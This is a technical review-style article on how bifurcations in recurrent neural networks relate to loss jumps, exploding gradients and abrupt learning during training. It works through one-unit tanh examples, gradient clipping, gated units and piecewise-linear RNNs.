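# Bifurcations during the training of recurrent networks and the sudden learning of strategies

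## Attractors, bifurcations and training in recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network (RNN) has an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates at each time step from the previous state and the current input. Because the state carries over between steps, an RNN can hold information about earlier inputs. This also makes it a dynamical system, and the mathematics of dynamical systems describes where its state settles and how that depends on the weights. Training usually changes the weights in small steps, and the loss (a measure of the network's error on its task) often falls in small steps too. But the loss may also stay on a plateau for thousands of updates and then drop suddenly, or a network that has nearly mastered its task may fail at it a few updates later. Bifurcation theory, the study of how small changes in a parameter produce qualitative changes in dynamics, offers an explanation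 for both events, though researchers disagree about how much it explains.

### Where the state settles

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) gives the rule for updating the network's state as x(t) = F(x(t−1), u(t), θ), where u is the input and θ denotes all the weights and biases. Typically F multiplies the previous state by a matrix of recurrent weights, adds the weighted input and a bias, and applies a squashing function such as tanh. When F is applied repeatedly with constant or no input, the state settles somewhere in the cases that matter most here, though it can also wander chaotically or grow without limit.

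The simplest resting place is a fixed point, a state x* for which F(x*) = x*. Whether nearby states approach it depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F at x*, which describes how a small displacement grows or shrinks in one step. If all the eigenvalues of the Jacobian have absolute value below 1, every small displacement dies out and the fixed point is stable. A single eigenvalue with absolute value above 1 makes it unstable. A fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others is a saddle. (For networks in continuous time, which follow a differential equation, stability requires eigenvalues with negative real parts instead.)

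A network can also settle into a repeating pattern. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) defines a k-cycle as k distinct states that the network visits in turn. The product of the Jacobians at those states determines whether the cycle is stable. In one of the paper's networks, trained on the membrane voltage of a rodent cortical neuron, a stable 39-cycle corresponded to the neuron's spiking.

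Stable fixed points and stable cycles are attractors, sets of states to which nearby states converge. Some networks also have lines or rings of fixed points, which can store a continuous quantity such as an angle. An attractor's basin is the set of all starting states that lead to it, and a separatrix is the boundary between two basins. Two nearby states on opposite sides of a separatrix end up far apart.

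Trajectories slow down in some regions of state space without stopping. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, define a slow point of a system ẋ = f(x) as a state where ½‖f(x)‖² has a local minimum above zero. For a discrete-time network, the step F(x) − x replaces f(x). In a large network, researchers have to look for fixed points by numerical search, which can also return slow points.

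### A unit that stores one bit

One unit connected to itself is enough to show most of this. Its update is

x(t+1) = tanh(w x(t) + b),

with a recurrent weight w and a bias b. The Jacobian is a single number here, and at a fixed point it equals w(1 − x²), because the derivative of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z) and tanh(wx + b) is x itself.

When b = 0, the state x = 0 is always a fixed point, and the update has slope w there. Knorozova and Ronca (2024) analysed this update in *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* to find out which formal languages such units can recognise. They prove that for w between 0 and 1 there is exactly one fixed point, whatever the bias. The unit's state decays to that point from any starting value. With b = 0, as w rises past 1, the fixed point at 0 loses its stability and two new stable ones split off from it, one positive and one negative.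 This is called a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of its diagram.

At w = 2 the two stable states lie at about ±0.958, where the slope is 0.17. A state that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 in its first five steps. All positive starting states converge to 0.958 and all negative ones to −0.958, so the unstable point at 0 is the separatrix. The unit therefore stores one bit, the sign of its starting state, until something disturbs it. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) uses this bistability to design a gated memory cell. It proves that the cell also undergoes a pitchfork bifurcation when its self-weight passes 1, with the same positive and negative basins.

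Now keep w at 2 and raise the bias. The positive state hardly moves, while the negative one and the separatrix drift towards each other:

| Bias b | Negative stable state | Unstable state (separatrix) | Positive stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.958 | 0 | 0.958 |
| 0.3 | −0.908 | −0.311 | 0.978 |
| 0.5 | −0.802 | −0.585 | 0.986 |
| 0.533 | −0.707 | −0.707 | 0.987 |
| 0.6 | none | none | 0.989 |

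*Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) shows from the slopes that when all three fixed points exist, the outer two are stable and the middle one is unstable. At a bias of about 0.533 the negative state meets the separatrix, and beyond that value neither exists. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable fixed point merge and disappear or, in the opposite direction, appear together. By symmetry, the positive state vanishes when the bias falls below about −0.533. Outside these limits the unit has only one attractor, so it can no longer store a bit.

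The limit follows from a tangency condition. Fixed points are the places where the curve y = tanh(wx + b) crosses the line y = x. Two crossings merge when the curve only touches the line, and there the two have the same slope:

w(1 − x²) = 1, so x = ±√(1 − 1/w).

For w = 2 this gives x = ±0.707. The state must also be a fixed point, which means that b = artanh(x) − wx. Putting in x = −0.707 gives b = −0.881 + 1.414 = 0.533, and x = +0.707 gives −0.533. For any w above 1 the same steps lead to

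b = ±[√(w(w − 1)) − artanh √(1 − 1/w)].

The unit therefore tolerates a bias of up to about 0.208 in either direction at w = 1.5 and about 1.303 at w = 3, so a stronger self-connection makes the memory more robust to bias. In the plane of w and b, the two limits form curves that meet at a cusp at w = 1, b = 0, and the region between them contains all the units that can store a bit. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) derives the equivalent result for a continuous-time neuron with a logistic activation function. The cusp is then at w = 4, because the maximum slope of the logistic function is 1/4, compared with 1 for tanh.

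The pitchfork occurs only when b is exactly zero. With a bias of 0.1 and w rising from below 1, the single fixed point shifts smoothly to higher values instead of splitting. At w ≈ 1.30, a stable and an unstable fixed point appear together some distance away from it, in a saddle-node bifurcation. Trained networks seldom have perfect symmetry unless someone builds it in, which is one reason saddle-node bifurcations come up so often in this literature.

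Just beyond the limit, the unit still slows down near where the fixed point vanished. At b = 0.6 no fixed point remains on the negative side, but at x = −0.741 the state moves by only 0.034 per step. A unit that starts from its old resting state at −0.958 moves slowly through this region and needs twelve steps to change sign. The state −0.741 is a slow point of the kind called a ghost.

The state in this example also depends on its history. If the bias b rises slowly from −1 to 1, the state stays negative until b passes 0.533 and then jumps to nearly 1. On the way back, it stays positive until b falls below −0.533. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) finds the same kind of bistability in a single neuron with a decaying activation. In 1992, Kenji Doya used a one-unit example to show that a learning rule which adjusts one parameter can push the unit across a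 saddle-node bifurcation. Eisenmann and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, he was the first to observe this. At the bifurcation the unit's output jumps, and if the desired output lies inside the gap, no value of the parameter produces it.

Inputs are easy to include in this case because they add to the bias. With w = 2 and b = 0, an input of 0.6 held for twelve steps turns a stored −1 into a +1, whereas an input of 0.5 never flips the bit, however long it lasts. A single-step pulse has to exceed 1.915 to flip it. Attractors are harder to define in larger networks with changing inputs. Pascanu and colleagues deal with this by splitting the update into a fixed map and a time-varying map that carries the input. Another common method is to freeze the input at one value, such as its value during a memory delay, and study the resulting dynamics.

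### Other bifurcations

*Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) lists five bifurcations of fixed points, including the pitchfork and the saddle-node, that can occur in discrete time when a single parameter varies. The table gives the normal form of each, which is the simplest equation that produces the bifurcation. Here h is the state, and the bifurcation occurs as μ rises through zero.

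| Bifurcation | Critical eigenvalue | What happens | Next value of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle-node | +1 | A stable and an unstable fixed point appear together | h + μ − h² |
| Pitchfork | +1 | A fixed point loses stability and two stable ones split off | (1 + μ)h − h³ |
| Transcritical | +1 | Two fixed points meet and exchange stability | (1 + μ)h − h² |
| Flip | −1 | A fixed point loses stability and a stable 2-cycle surrounds it | −(1 + μ)h + h³ |
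| Neimark-Sacker | A complex pair of absolute value 1 | A fixed point loses stability and a closed loop surrounds it | Rotation of (1 + μ)h − \|h\|²h |

The continuous-time counterpart of the Neimark-Sacker bifurcation is the Hopf bifurcation, in which a resting state is replaced by a steady oscillation. Both need at least two state variables, so neither can occur in the one-unit network, but a flip can. With b = 0, the fixed point at 0 loses stability as w falls below −1, and at w = −2 the state alternates between 0.958 and −0.958.

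### How training moves the weights

Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The standard way to compute these responses in a recurrent network is backpropagation through time, which treats copies of the network, one per time step, as the layers of a deep network with shared weights. It runs the input forward through these layers and carries the error backwards from the last step to the first. The influence of the state at an early step on a later error is a product of Jacobians, one for each step in between. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of how neural models compute and learn, list backpropagation through time among the few methods that large-scale training still relies on.

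In the one-unit network, each factor of that product is w(1 − x²), which also determines stability. Near the stable state at 0.958, each step multiplies the influence by 0.17, so less than a ten-millionth of it remains after ten steps. Near the unstable state at 0, each step doubles the influence, so ten steps multiply it by 1,024. Whether gradients vanish or explode over long delays therefore depends on where the attractors and separatrices lie.

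Over many updates the weights trace a path through parameter space, and the position along this path can serve as the parameter of a bifurcation diagram. Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, used learning time as this parameter and followed the fixed points of an 81-neuron Hopfield network, a type of recurrent network that stores memories as attractors. New attractors that could serve as memories appeared through saddle-node bifurcations, always in pairs because the network is symmetric. Eisenmann and colleagues plot fixed points and cycles against training epoch in the same way. Gradient descent, however, changes many weights at once in discrete steps, so a bifurcation at some update means that an attractor exists for the weights before the update but not after it, or the reverse.

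### Two landscapes and two kinds of jump

The word "landscape" has two uses in this field. An attractor landscape covers the possible states of one network with fixed weights, and the state moves across it as the network runs. A loss landscape covers the possible weights, and the weights move across it during training. For the one-unit network, the attractor landscape is a line from −1 to 1 with one or two stable states, and the loss landscape is a surface over the plane of w and b. Each point on that plane has its own attractor landscape. A bifurcation curve is a line in weight space where the attractor landscape changes qualitatively. Whether the loss landscape has a cliff in the same place is an empirical question.

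Suppose the unit starts in a positive or a negative state, with equal probability, and must be at +1 or −1, respectively, 50 steps later. The loss is the squared error. At w = 0.5 and b = 0, the state decays to zero in both cases and the loss is 1. At w = 2, the loss is about 0.002. A path from the first setting to the second crosses the pitchfork, and the loss falls along the way. If training then raises the bias from 0.5 to 0.6, both cases end near +1, and the loss rises from about 0.02 to almost 2.

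A sudden fall in the loss is called a loss drop, and a sudden rise is called a loss spike. A long plateau in performance followed by a loss drop is called abrupt learning. "Loss jump" covers both drops and spikes, so the phrase can hide a disagreement about which event needs explaining. Eisenmann and colleagues mostly report spikes. Their model of the cortical neuron already reproduced the recorded voltage well when a bifurcation sent its states towards minus infinity. Hazelden and Shea-Brown, by contrast, show a sharp drop near a pitchfork bifurcation in a network learning to imitate another network's trajectories. They also trained an RNN to approach one of two fixed points from some starting states and a closed orbit from others. Around the bifurcations that produced the fixed points, the loss on the fixed-point part of the task dropped while the loss on the orbit part rose. The same event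 can therefore be a drop or a spike, depending on which error one plots.

A bifurcation also need not coincide with a change in loss, because it changes the network's long-run behavior, while the loss is measured on trials of limited length. At w = 2 and b = 0.6 the negative attractor no longer exists, yet a state that starts at −0.958 is still at −0.70 after five steps, so a task with a five-step delay would be barely harder than before. Below the pitchfork, at w = 0.98 and b = 0, the unit has only one attractor, but a state that starts at 1 is still at about 0.32 after ten steps, and its sign is easy to read. If a task used only the positive state, losing the negative one would not change the loss. Hazelden and Shea-Brown warn against assuming that every loss jump marks an isolated bifurcation.

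These facts have led to three views of sudden change in training. Researchers from Doya to Eisenmann and colleagues have argued that bifurcations disrupt gradient learning, because a small step across one can make the loss jump sharply and gradients explode or vanish. Others hold that networks gain new abilities through bifurcations, since a network that needs two attractors for its task cannot solve it until a bifurcation has created them. In contrast to both, the model of Dinc and colleagues supports the view that abrupt learning often needs no bifurcation, because a ghost can delay the state for as long as the task requires even when there is no fixed point.

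## The view that bifurcations disrupt gradient learning

Gradient descent relies on small changes in the weights causing small changes in the output, as they always do in a feedforward network with smooth units. Doya (1991), in *A Study of Learning Algorithms for Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed out that this fails in recurrent networks at certain bifurcations. The output jumps at saddle-node bifurcations, as in the one-unit network, and also at subcritical Hopf bifurcations, where a resting state loses its stability and no small oscillation takes its place. The error function then has a step, and a gradient computed on one side carries no information about the other. When Doya trained small networks of continuous-time units to reproduce waveforms, the error sometimes rose abruptly, but he inferred the bifurcations from these rises and did not locate them.

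Bifurcation points usually occupy no volume in weight space, so a randomly chosen setting of the weights almost never lies on one. Doya argued that training must still cross a bifurcation for most significant tasks. If the network must hold several stable states or sustain an oscillation, and starts out able to do neither, it has to pass through one. In the worst case, he wrote, learning never converges. *Bifurcations in the learning of recurrent neural networks* (Doya, 1992) is a conference paper devoted to the problem, and later authors cite him for the claim that crossing a bifurcation makes the gradient explode.

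### How a gradient explodes

Backpropagation through time adds up the effects that the weights θ had on the state at every earlier step. For the error E(t) at step t, the sum is

∂E(t)/∂θ = Σₖ ∂E(t)/∂x(t) · [J(t) J(t−1) … J(k+1)] · ∂⁺x(k)/∂θ,

where J(i) is the Jacobian of the update at step i. The last factor is the immediate effect of the weights on the state at step k, ignoring their effect on earlier states. The product in brackets is what makes a gradient vanish or explode over long delays. With several units, it grows exponentially if many Jacobians in a row stretch disturbances along the same direction.

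Pascanu and colleagues derive a threshold for exploding gradients from the steepest slope of the activation function. In a network with one unit, gradients can explode only if the recurrent weight exceeds 1 in absolute value for tanh, or 4 for the logistic function. These are also the values above which a unit with a positive weight can store a bit, so a single unit cannot acquire two stable states without entering the region where its gradients can explode.

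The one-unit network with w = 2 shows what happens near a bifurcation. Suppose that the state rests at the positive fixed point x and the bias b changes slightly. Each step adds a direct effect of 1 − x², and each later step multiplies what is already there by w(1 − x²). The total is a geometric series:

dx/db = (1 − x²) / (1 − w(1 − x²)).

| Bias b | Positive stable state | Factor per step | Sensitivity dx/db |
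|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.958 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.802 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| −0.53 | 0.738 | 0.91 | about 5 |
| −0.533 | 0.707 | 1 | infinite |

Close to the limit, the sensitivity grows as the inverse square root of the remaining distance, so it doubles only when the distance shrinks to a quarter. This makes the gradient a weak signal of how close the limit is. At b = −0.5, for example, the sensitivity is still moderate, but a further step of 0.04 destroys the attractor.

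The infinite value also requires an infinitely long trial. For a unit that starts at the merging point and runs for 50 steps, the series sums to 50 × 0.5 = 25, which is large but grows only linearly with the number of steps. Exponential growth starts beyond the bifurcation, when the state drifts past the ghost and falls through the region between 0.707 and −0.707, where each factor exceeds 1.

### A target that small steps do not reach

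Doya's concern about convergence applies even without exploding gradients. Suppose the unit starts each trial at 0.958, and the task is to settle at 0.5. With w fixed at 2, gradient descent lowers the bias and the output falls smoothly to 0.707, where the squared error is about 0.04. One more step removes the positive attractor, so the state drops to about −0.987 and the error rises to 2.2. Gradient descent then raises the bias, the positive attractor returns, and training can cross the bifurcation back and forth indefinitely. If the state carries over from one trial to the next, hysteresis worsens the problem, because the unit stays negative until the bias rises above 0.533.

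A second adjustable weight makes the target reachable in principle. For example, the unit has a stable state at 0.5 when w = 1.2 and b ≈ −0.05. But gradient descent does not reach the target from w = 2 and b = 0. With very small steps, it lowers both parameters until they meet the saddle-node curve near w = 1.71 and b = −0.33, where the output is still 0.64.

Doya also described the exploding gradient. One of his learning algorithms calculates the sensitivity of every unit to every weight as the network runs. When training makes the trajectory temporarily unstable, these sensitivities can grow exponentially and cause what he called a "destructively rapid change of the weights". He suggested limiting the speed of weight changes, for example with a sigmoid function. However, some of the error curves he cited for their abrupt rises came from a simpler algorithm, which ignores the effects that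 travel around recurrent loops. That algorithm computes no long product of Jacobians, so an exploding product cannot have caused those rises, although a jump in the output could have.

### Crossing a separatrix without a bifurcation

Using Doya's one-unit example, with a recurrent weight of 5 and an adjustable bias, Pascanu and colleagues argued that crossing a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the gradient to explode, which weakens Doya's claim. A bifurcation changes the whole attractor landscape, but the loss depends on the states the network visits. Whether the gradient explodes therefore depends on whether a small change in the weights sends the current state to a different attractor.

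The unit with w = 2 illustrates both halves of the argument. Suppose its state starts at 0.1. At a critical bias of −0.0997, the separatrix is also at 0.1, and the state stays there. With a slightly higher bias the state climbs to 0.946, and with a slightly lower one it falls to −0.966. Both attractors exist throughout, and the nearest bifurcation is far away, at a bias of −0.533. Yet at the critical bias the Jacobian of every step is 1.98, so the sensitivity of the state to the bias reaches about 935 after ten steps and about 7 × 10¹⁴ after 50. Any starting state x₀ between −0.707 and 0.707 has such a critical bias, at artanh(x₀) − 2x₀. So at every bias between the unit's only two bifurcations, some starting state changes basin.

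A task that uses only the positive state is hardly affected when the negative attractor vanishes. At that bifurcation, the sensitivity of the positive state to the bias is only about 0.03.

Pascanu and colleagues treat the loss of an occupied attractor as a kind of basin crossing, so Doya's examples are special cases. Their condition also covers the effect of inputs. An input can push the state across a separatrix while the weights stay the same, and a small change in the weights can determine whether the state crosses. However, the argument concerns long trials and does not address chaotic networks, where nearby states separate without a basin boundary between them.

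### Steep walls and gradient clipping

A basin crossing appears as a steep wall on the loss surface. Pascanu and colleagues took a single logistic unit that starts at 0.5 and must produce 0.7 after 50 steps, and plotted its squared error against its weight and bias. The surface has a broad, gently sloping region that ends at such a wall.

They used a linear unit without bias to explain why the curvature is also high there. Its state after t steps is x₀wᵗ. The first derivative with respect to w is t·x₀·wᵗ⁻¹ and the second is t(t − 1)·x₀·wᵗ⁻². For x₀ = 0.5 and t = 50, the first derivative is 0.14 at w = 0.9, but at w = 1.1 it is about 2,670 and the second derivative is about 119,000. They hypothesized that nonlinear networks behave similarly, with gradient and curvature exploding along the same direction.

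An ordinary gradient step is proportional to the gradient, so a step taken at the wall can carry the weights far across the loss surface. Gradient clipping limits its length. If g is the gradient and c a chosen threshold, the rule is

if ‖g‖ ≥ c, replace g by c·g/‖g‖.

Clipping the gradient's norm preserves the direction of the step and leaves gradients with norms below the threshold c unchanged. Pascanu and colleagues recommended choosing c by looking at the average gradient norm over many updates. Tomas Mikolov, one of Pascanu's two coauthors, had earlier clipped each component of the gradient separately, which can change the direction of the step.

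Suppose the unit in the example with starting state 0.1 must reach 1 after ten steps. At the critical bias, the gradient of the squared error is about −1,680. With a learning rate of 0.01, the unclipped step raises the bias by almost 17. The unit then goes to 1 from every starting state, and its tanh is so saturated that practically no gradient remains to lower the bias again. With clipping at c = 1, the bias rises by only 0.01, which is enough to move the separatrix below 0.1 and still leaves the unit able to store a bit.

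In practice, clipping lowered the training error on predicting the next character of English text from 1.46 to 1.34 bits per character, and the test error from 1.50 to 1.42. Because the training error fell too, Pascanu and colleagues concluded that clipping had solved an optimisation problem and was not acting as a regulariser. But the result does not show where the large gradients came from. They could have come from bifurcations, basin crossings or chaotic dynamics. Clipping also does not remove a step in the loss, because even a short move across a saddle-node bifurcation can destroy the attractor that a network is using.

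Clipping also does not prevent vanishing gradients. In another experiment, a network had to report the order of two symbols in a long sequence. Neither plain gradient descent nor the clipped version solved the task for sequences longer than 20 steps. With an added penalty that kept the backward error signal from shrinking, the clipped version succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps. Gradients vanish when the state converges to an attractor. Pascanu and colleagues noted that the penalty, by preventing this convergence, keeps the state nearer to the boundaries between basins, where gradients are more likely to explode.

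### A task that requires a nearby bifurcation

In some tasks the solution itself lies next to a bifurcation. In *Learning to predict a context-free language*, Bodén, Wiles and colleagues (1999) trained networks on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, a number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network received one symbol at a time and had to predict the next. It cannot predict when the a's will end, but once the first b arrives it can predict everything that follows if it has counted the a's. Each network had only two hidden units, both recurrent, with logistic activation functions.

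About 200 networks succeeded, and all used essentially the same strategy. As the network reads the a's, the first hidden unit alternates above and below a stable fixed point in shrinking swings. The size of the last swing encodes the number of a's. The second unit then alternates around an unstable fixed point in growing swings, and the network predicts the start of a new string when these swings pass a threshold.

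The network can count high only if the swings shrink slowly. If the slope of the update at the fixed point is −0.5, a displacement falls to 0.0002 of its original size after twelve steps, which is too small to read reliably. At −0.9, it falls only to 0.28. The slope must therefore be close to −1, where a flip bifurcation occurs. The first unit must stay just on the stable side of this bifurcation and the second just on the unstable side.

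Training often failed. With the best settings, 60% of networks found a solution within 20,000 strings, and on average around 20% did. Bodén and colleagues tracked the weights and saw them move smoothly towards the bifurcation border, fluctuate irregularly near it, and then leave the useful region in one large change. They then took a successful network, varied the self-weight and bias of one hidden unit, and calculated the gradient at each setting. Near the border the gradient varied wildly in size and direction, which they compared to "deep narrow potholes" in the error surface. Longer strings made the surface more complex. The sudden weight changes did not correlate with differences in length between successive strings, which rules out those differences as the explanation.

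This supports the view that bifurcations make learning difficult, but it differs from Doya's case. At a flip in a unit like this, a 2-cycle grows out of the fixed point from zero amplitude, so the attractor does not jump. The network fails because its count depends on whether successive swings shrink or grow, and by how much. Bodén and colleagues also found that the weight from the first hidden unit to the second strongly affects how the second oscillation starts. In one test network, they greatly reduced the instability by adjusting this weight and two related ones together, so the difficulty came both from the nearby bifurcation and from changing dependent weights independently.

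### Gated units

Later work applied the argument to gated networks, which most practitioners used in the 2010s because they were easier to train. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the input and the state, that controls how much of a signal passes through. In *Preventing Gradient Explosions in Gated Recurrent Units*, Kanai, Fujiwara and Iwamura (2017) studied the gated recurrent unit (GRU), in which one gate controls how much of the old state is kept and another controls how much of it enters the proposed new state. They attributed the GRU's exploding gradients to bifurcations and criticised gradient clipping as a heuristic, since users have to find the threshold by trial and error.

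Without input, the form of GRU that Kanai and colleagues studied has a fixed point at zero, where both gates equal one half. The Jacobian there is ½I + ¼W, where I is the identity matrix and W holds the recurrent weights of the proposed state. If W stretches every vector by a factor of less than 2, the Jacobian shrinks every displacement, so the fixed point is stable. They enforced this condition after each update by reducing any singular value of W (the factor by which W stretches vectors along one of a set of perpendicular directions) that exceeded a limit just below 2. They reported that GRUs could then learn language and music modelling without gradient clipping, and with better accuracy.

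The guarantee covers only the fixed point at zero. For example, a single GRU with a recurrent weight of 1.9 whose second gate opens fully when the state is clearly positive has another stable state near 0.95, even though zero is also stable. Such a state can appear or vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation, which the constraint does not prevent. The experiments therefore show that limiting W can replace clipping, but they do not establish that the instability of the zero state caused the explosions.

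Rehmer and Kroll (2022), in *The effect of the forget gate on bifurcation boundaries and dynamics*, asked where bifurcations lie in weight space and how likely training is to encounter them. For a single tanh unit, they calculated the gradient of the fixed point with respect to w and b over a grid from −2 to 2. The gradients were large along the bifurcation boundaries and small elsewhere. They also ran plain gradient descent from w = 1.02 and b = 0, just above the pitchfork, towards an optimum near w = 0.53. The large gradient at the start moved the weights into a flat region, from which they needed many steps to return. According to the formula for dx/db, the sensitivity of the positive state to the bias is about 24 at this starting point, compared with 0.10 at w = 2. The attractor moves continuously through a pitchfork, so a large gradient can disrupt training even when the output does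 not jump.

Rehmer and Kroll tested about 24 million recurrent networks with two tanh units, using every combination of six parameters between −1.6 and 1.6 in steps of 0.2. About 40% did not have a single, globally stable fixed point, compared with about 12% for a similar network with a forget gate. They concluded that gated networks are easier to train because they rarely encounter bifurcations, not because they solve the vanishing gradient problem.

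Their equation for the gated unit limits this conclusion. The update is

x(t+1) = z·x(t) + (1 − z)·tanh(w·x(t) + b),

where z is the forget gate. At a fixed point, x = zx + (1 − z)tanh(wx + b), which for any z below 1 reduces to x = tanh(wx + b). The gate drops out. A gated unit therefore has the same fixed points as an ungated one, and its saddle-node bifurcations occur at the same values of w and b. With b = 0 the pitchfork also stays at w = 1, as Rehmer and Kroll found. What the gate does move is the flip bifurcation, from w = −1 to w = −(1 + z)/(1 − z). If the gate's own bias is 1, a common initial value, this is about −6.4, and if it is 2, about −15.8. So forget gates keep training away from unwanted oscillations, but a unit that needs two stable states must still cross the same boundary. The gate does slow the state's approach to its attractor, which can weaken the effect of a crossing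 in short trials.

### Bifurcations without jumps in performance

Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients*, tracked the attractors of larger networks during training and reached a different result. They compared a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used gated design, with two constrained networks. One was an LSTM whose weights they projected after every update into a region where the dynamics have only one fixed point. The other was an orthogonal network, whose recurrent matrix preserves the length of every vector. The unconstrained LSTM went through bifurcations as it learned, but they saw no connection between the bifurcations and jumps in performance.

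In one task, a constant input specified a frequency and the network had to generate a sine wave at that frequency. The LSTM's stable fixed point lost stability in a Neimark-Sacker bifurcation, and an oscillation appeared. The LSTM's final mean squared error was 0.0048. The constrained LSTM could not undergo this bifurcation and ended at 0.49, about the error of a constant output of zero. This result is consistent with Doya's claim that some tasks require a bifurcation, at least for a network that starts with a stable fixed point and generates its own output. The orthogonal network reached 0.0041 without this bifurcation, which its constraint rules out.

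A second task required the networks to remember the order of two symbols among distractors. With sequences of length 200, the LSTM's accuracy rose unsteadily but eventually reached 100%, while the constrained LSTM stayed near chance, 25%. At length 300 the LSTM failed too, but the orthogonal network still reached 99.5%. The orthogonal network had a cloud of fixed points that moved during training without a bifurcation. The third task was to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. The LSTM became chaotic for some constant inputs, yet its learning curve was smooth.

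Ribeiro and colleagues found that complicated dynamics can produce a difficult loss surface. They proved upper bounds on how steeply the loss and its gradient can change with the weights. If one update can stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor L, and L is above 1, the bound for the loss grows with the sequence length N as L²ᴺ, and the bound for its gradient as L³ᴺ. When L is below 1, neither bound grows with N. In a two-unit LSTM whose weights they scaled up gradually, the loss was full of local minima over the same range in which the dynamics were rich or chaotic. This suggests that the loss surface is rough across whole regions instead of having isolated walls at bifurcations. These are only upper bounds, however, so a network with L above 1 may still have a smooth loss, as the language model did.

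Several differences in design help explain why Ribeiro and colleagues' result departs from the earlier ones. They clipped every gradient at a norm of 0.25, whereas Rehmer and Kroll used unclipped descent and started next to a bifurcation. Clipping limits the large weight changes through which exploding gradients disrupt learning. The bifurcation in the sine task can also be gradual, with an oscillation that grows from a small amplitude, whereas Doya expected a jump at a saddle-node bifurcation. Finally, a network with 200 or more hidden units may gain or lose an attractor that none of its training trials reaches, and Pascanu and colleagues would predict that this has no effect on the loss.

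Ribeiro and colleagues drew their diagrams from the states that each network reached under constant input, after discarding hundreds of initial steps. In training, however, the inputs for the symbol and word tasks changed, and the loss depended on the early steps too. Such a diagram can miss an attractor if none of the chosen starting states lie in its basin, and it can show attractors that are irrelevant to the task. The researchers also compared the diagrams with the learning curves by eye, for a handful of networks. Their result is good evidence against the claim that every bifurcation disrupts training, but some of the bumps in the LSTM's learning curve may still have come from bifurcations. Settling this would require computing the attractors at each stage of training. This is possible for piecewise-linear networks, for which Eisenmann and colleagues have proved that gradients explode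 or vanish at certain bifurcations.

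## Loss jumps at bifurcations in piecewise-linear networks

A piecewise-linear RNN (PLRNN) follows a single linear rule in each region of its state space. Finding a fixed point within a region only requires solving linear equations, so researchers can calculate the network's attractors exactly. Eisenmann and colleagues used this property to prove formally, for the first time to their knowledge, that bifurcations and loss gradients are linked. They also wrote an algorithm that finds a PLRNN's fixed points and cycles at any stage of training, so researchers can check whether a loss jump coincides with a bifurcation.

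### Linear regions

The update of a PLRNN is

z(t) = A z(t−1) + W φ(z(t−1)) + C s(t) + h,

where z holds the states of M units. The diagonal matrix A determines how much of its own previous state each unit keeps, W connects the units to each other, C weights the input s, and h is a bias. The function φ is the rectifier, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a unit affects the others only while its state is positive.

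Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit whose state is positive and a 0 for each of the rest. Then φ(z) = Dz, and without input the update becomes

z(t) = (A + WD) z(t−1) + h.

D changes only when a unit changes sign. M units have 2ᴹ combinations of signs, so the state space is divided into 2ᴹ regions, each with its own matrix A + WD. The regions meet at borders where the state of one unit is zero.

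For a given D, the only candidate for a fixed point is z* = (I − A − WD)⁻¹h. It is a true fixed point if the signs of its components match D. Otherwise, it lies outside the region where D applies, and the network never rests there. Eisenmann and colleagues call such a point virtual.

One unit with a rectified connection to itself is enough to show the main results. (The general definition keeps W free of self-connections, but the worked examples in the paper allow them.) Its update is

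z(t+1) = a_R z(t) + h if z(t) > 0, and a_L z(t) + h otherwise,

with different slopes to the right and left of zero. The candidate on the right is h/(1 − a_R), which is a true fixed point when it is positive. The candidate on the left, h/(1 − a_L), has to be negative.

### Bifurcations at borders and at infinity

Within each region of a PLRNN, the update rule is linear and has at most one isolated fixed point, so two fixed points cannot merge there as they do in the tanh unit. Attractors instead appear and vanish at the borders between regions or at infinity.

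In a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, a fixed point or a point of a cycle moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1. With h = 1, the right-hand fixed point of the single unit is at 2 when a_R = 0.5, at 10 when a_R = 0.9 and at 100 when a_R = 0.99. When a_R exceeds 1, this fixed point becomes negative and therefore virtual, and any positive state grows without limit.

A border-collision bifurcation occurs when a fixed point or a point of a cycle reaches a border and the dynamics change qualitatively. The fixed point or cycle may lose stability as it crosses, or it may meet another fixed point or cycle at the border, and both disappear. *Nonlinear Instabilities in Computer Network Dynamics* (2025), which applies the same theory to a different system, notes that a linear approximation near the border is enough to find the possible outcomes. For the single unit, the two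 slopes therefore determine the outcome. The table shows what happens when a_R = 0.5 and h falls through zero, which moves the right-hand fixed point to the border.

| Left slope a_L | Just before (h > 0) | Just after (h < 0) | Long-run state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | One stable fixed point | One stable fixed point | Changes continuously, with no bifurcation |
| −1.5 | One stable fixed point | An unstable fixed point and a stable 2-cycle | Starts to oscillate with a small amplitude |
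| 2 | A stable and an unstable fixed point | No fixed point | Runs off to minus infinity |

The last row is the piecewise-linear counterpart of a saddle-node bifurcation.

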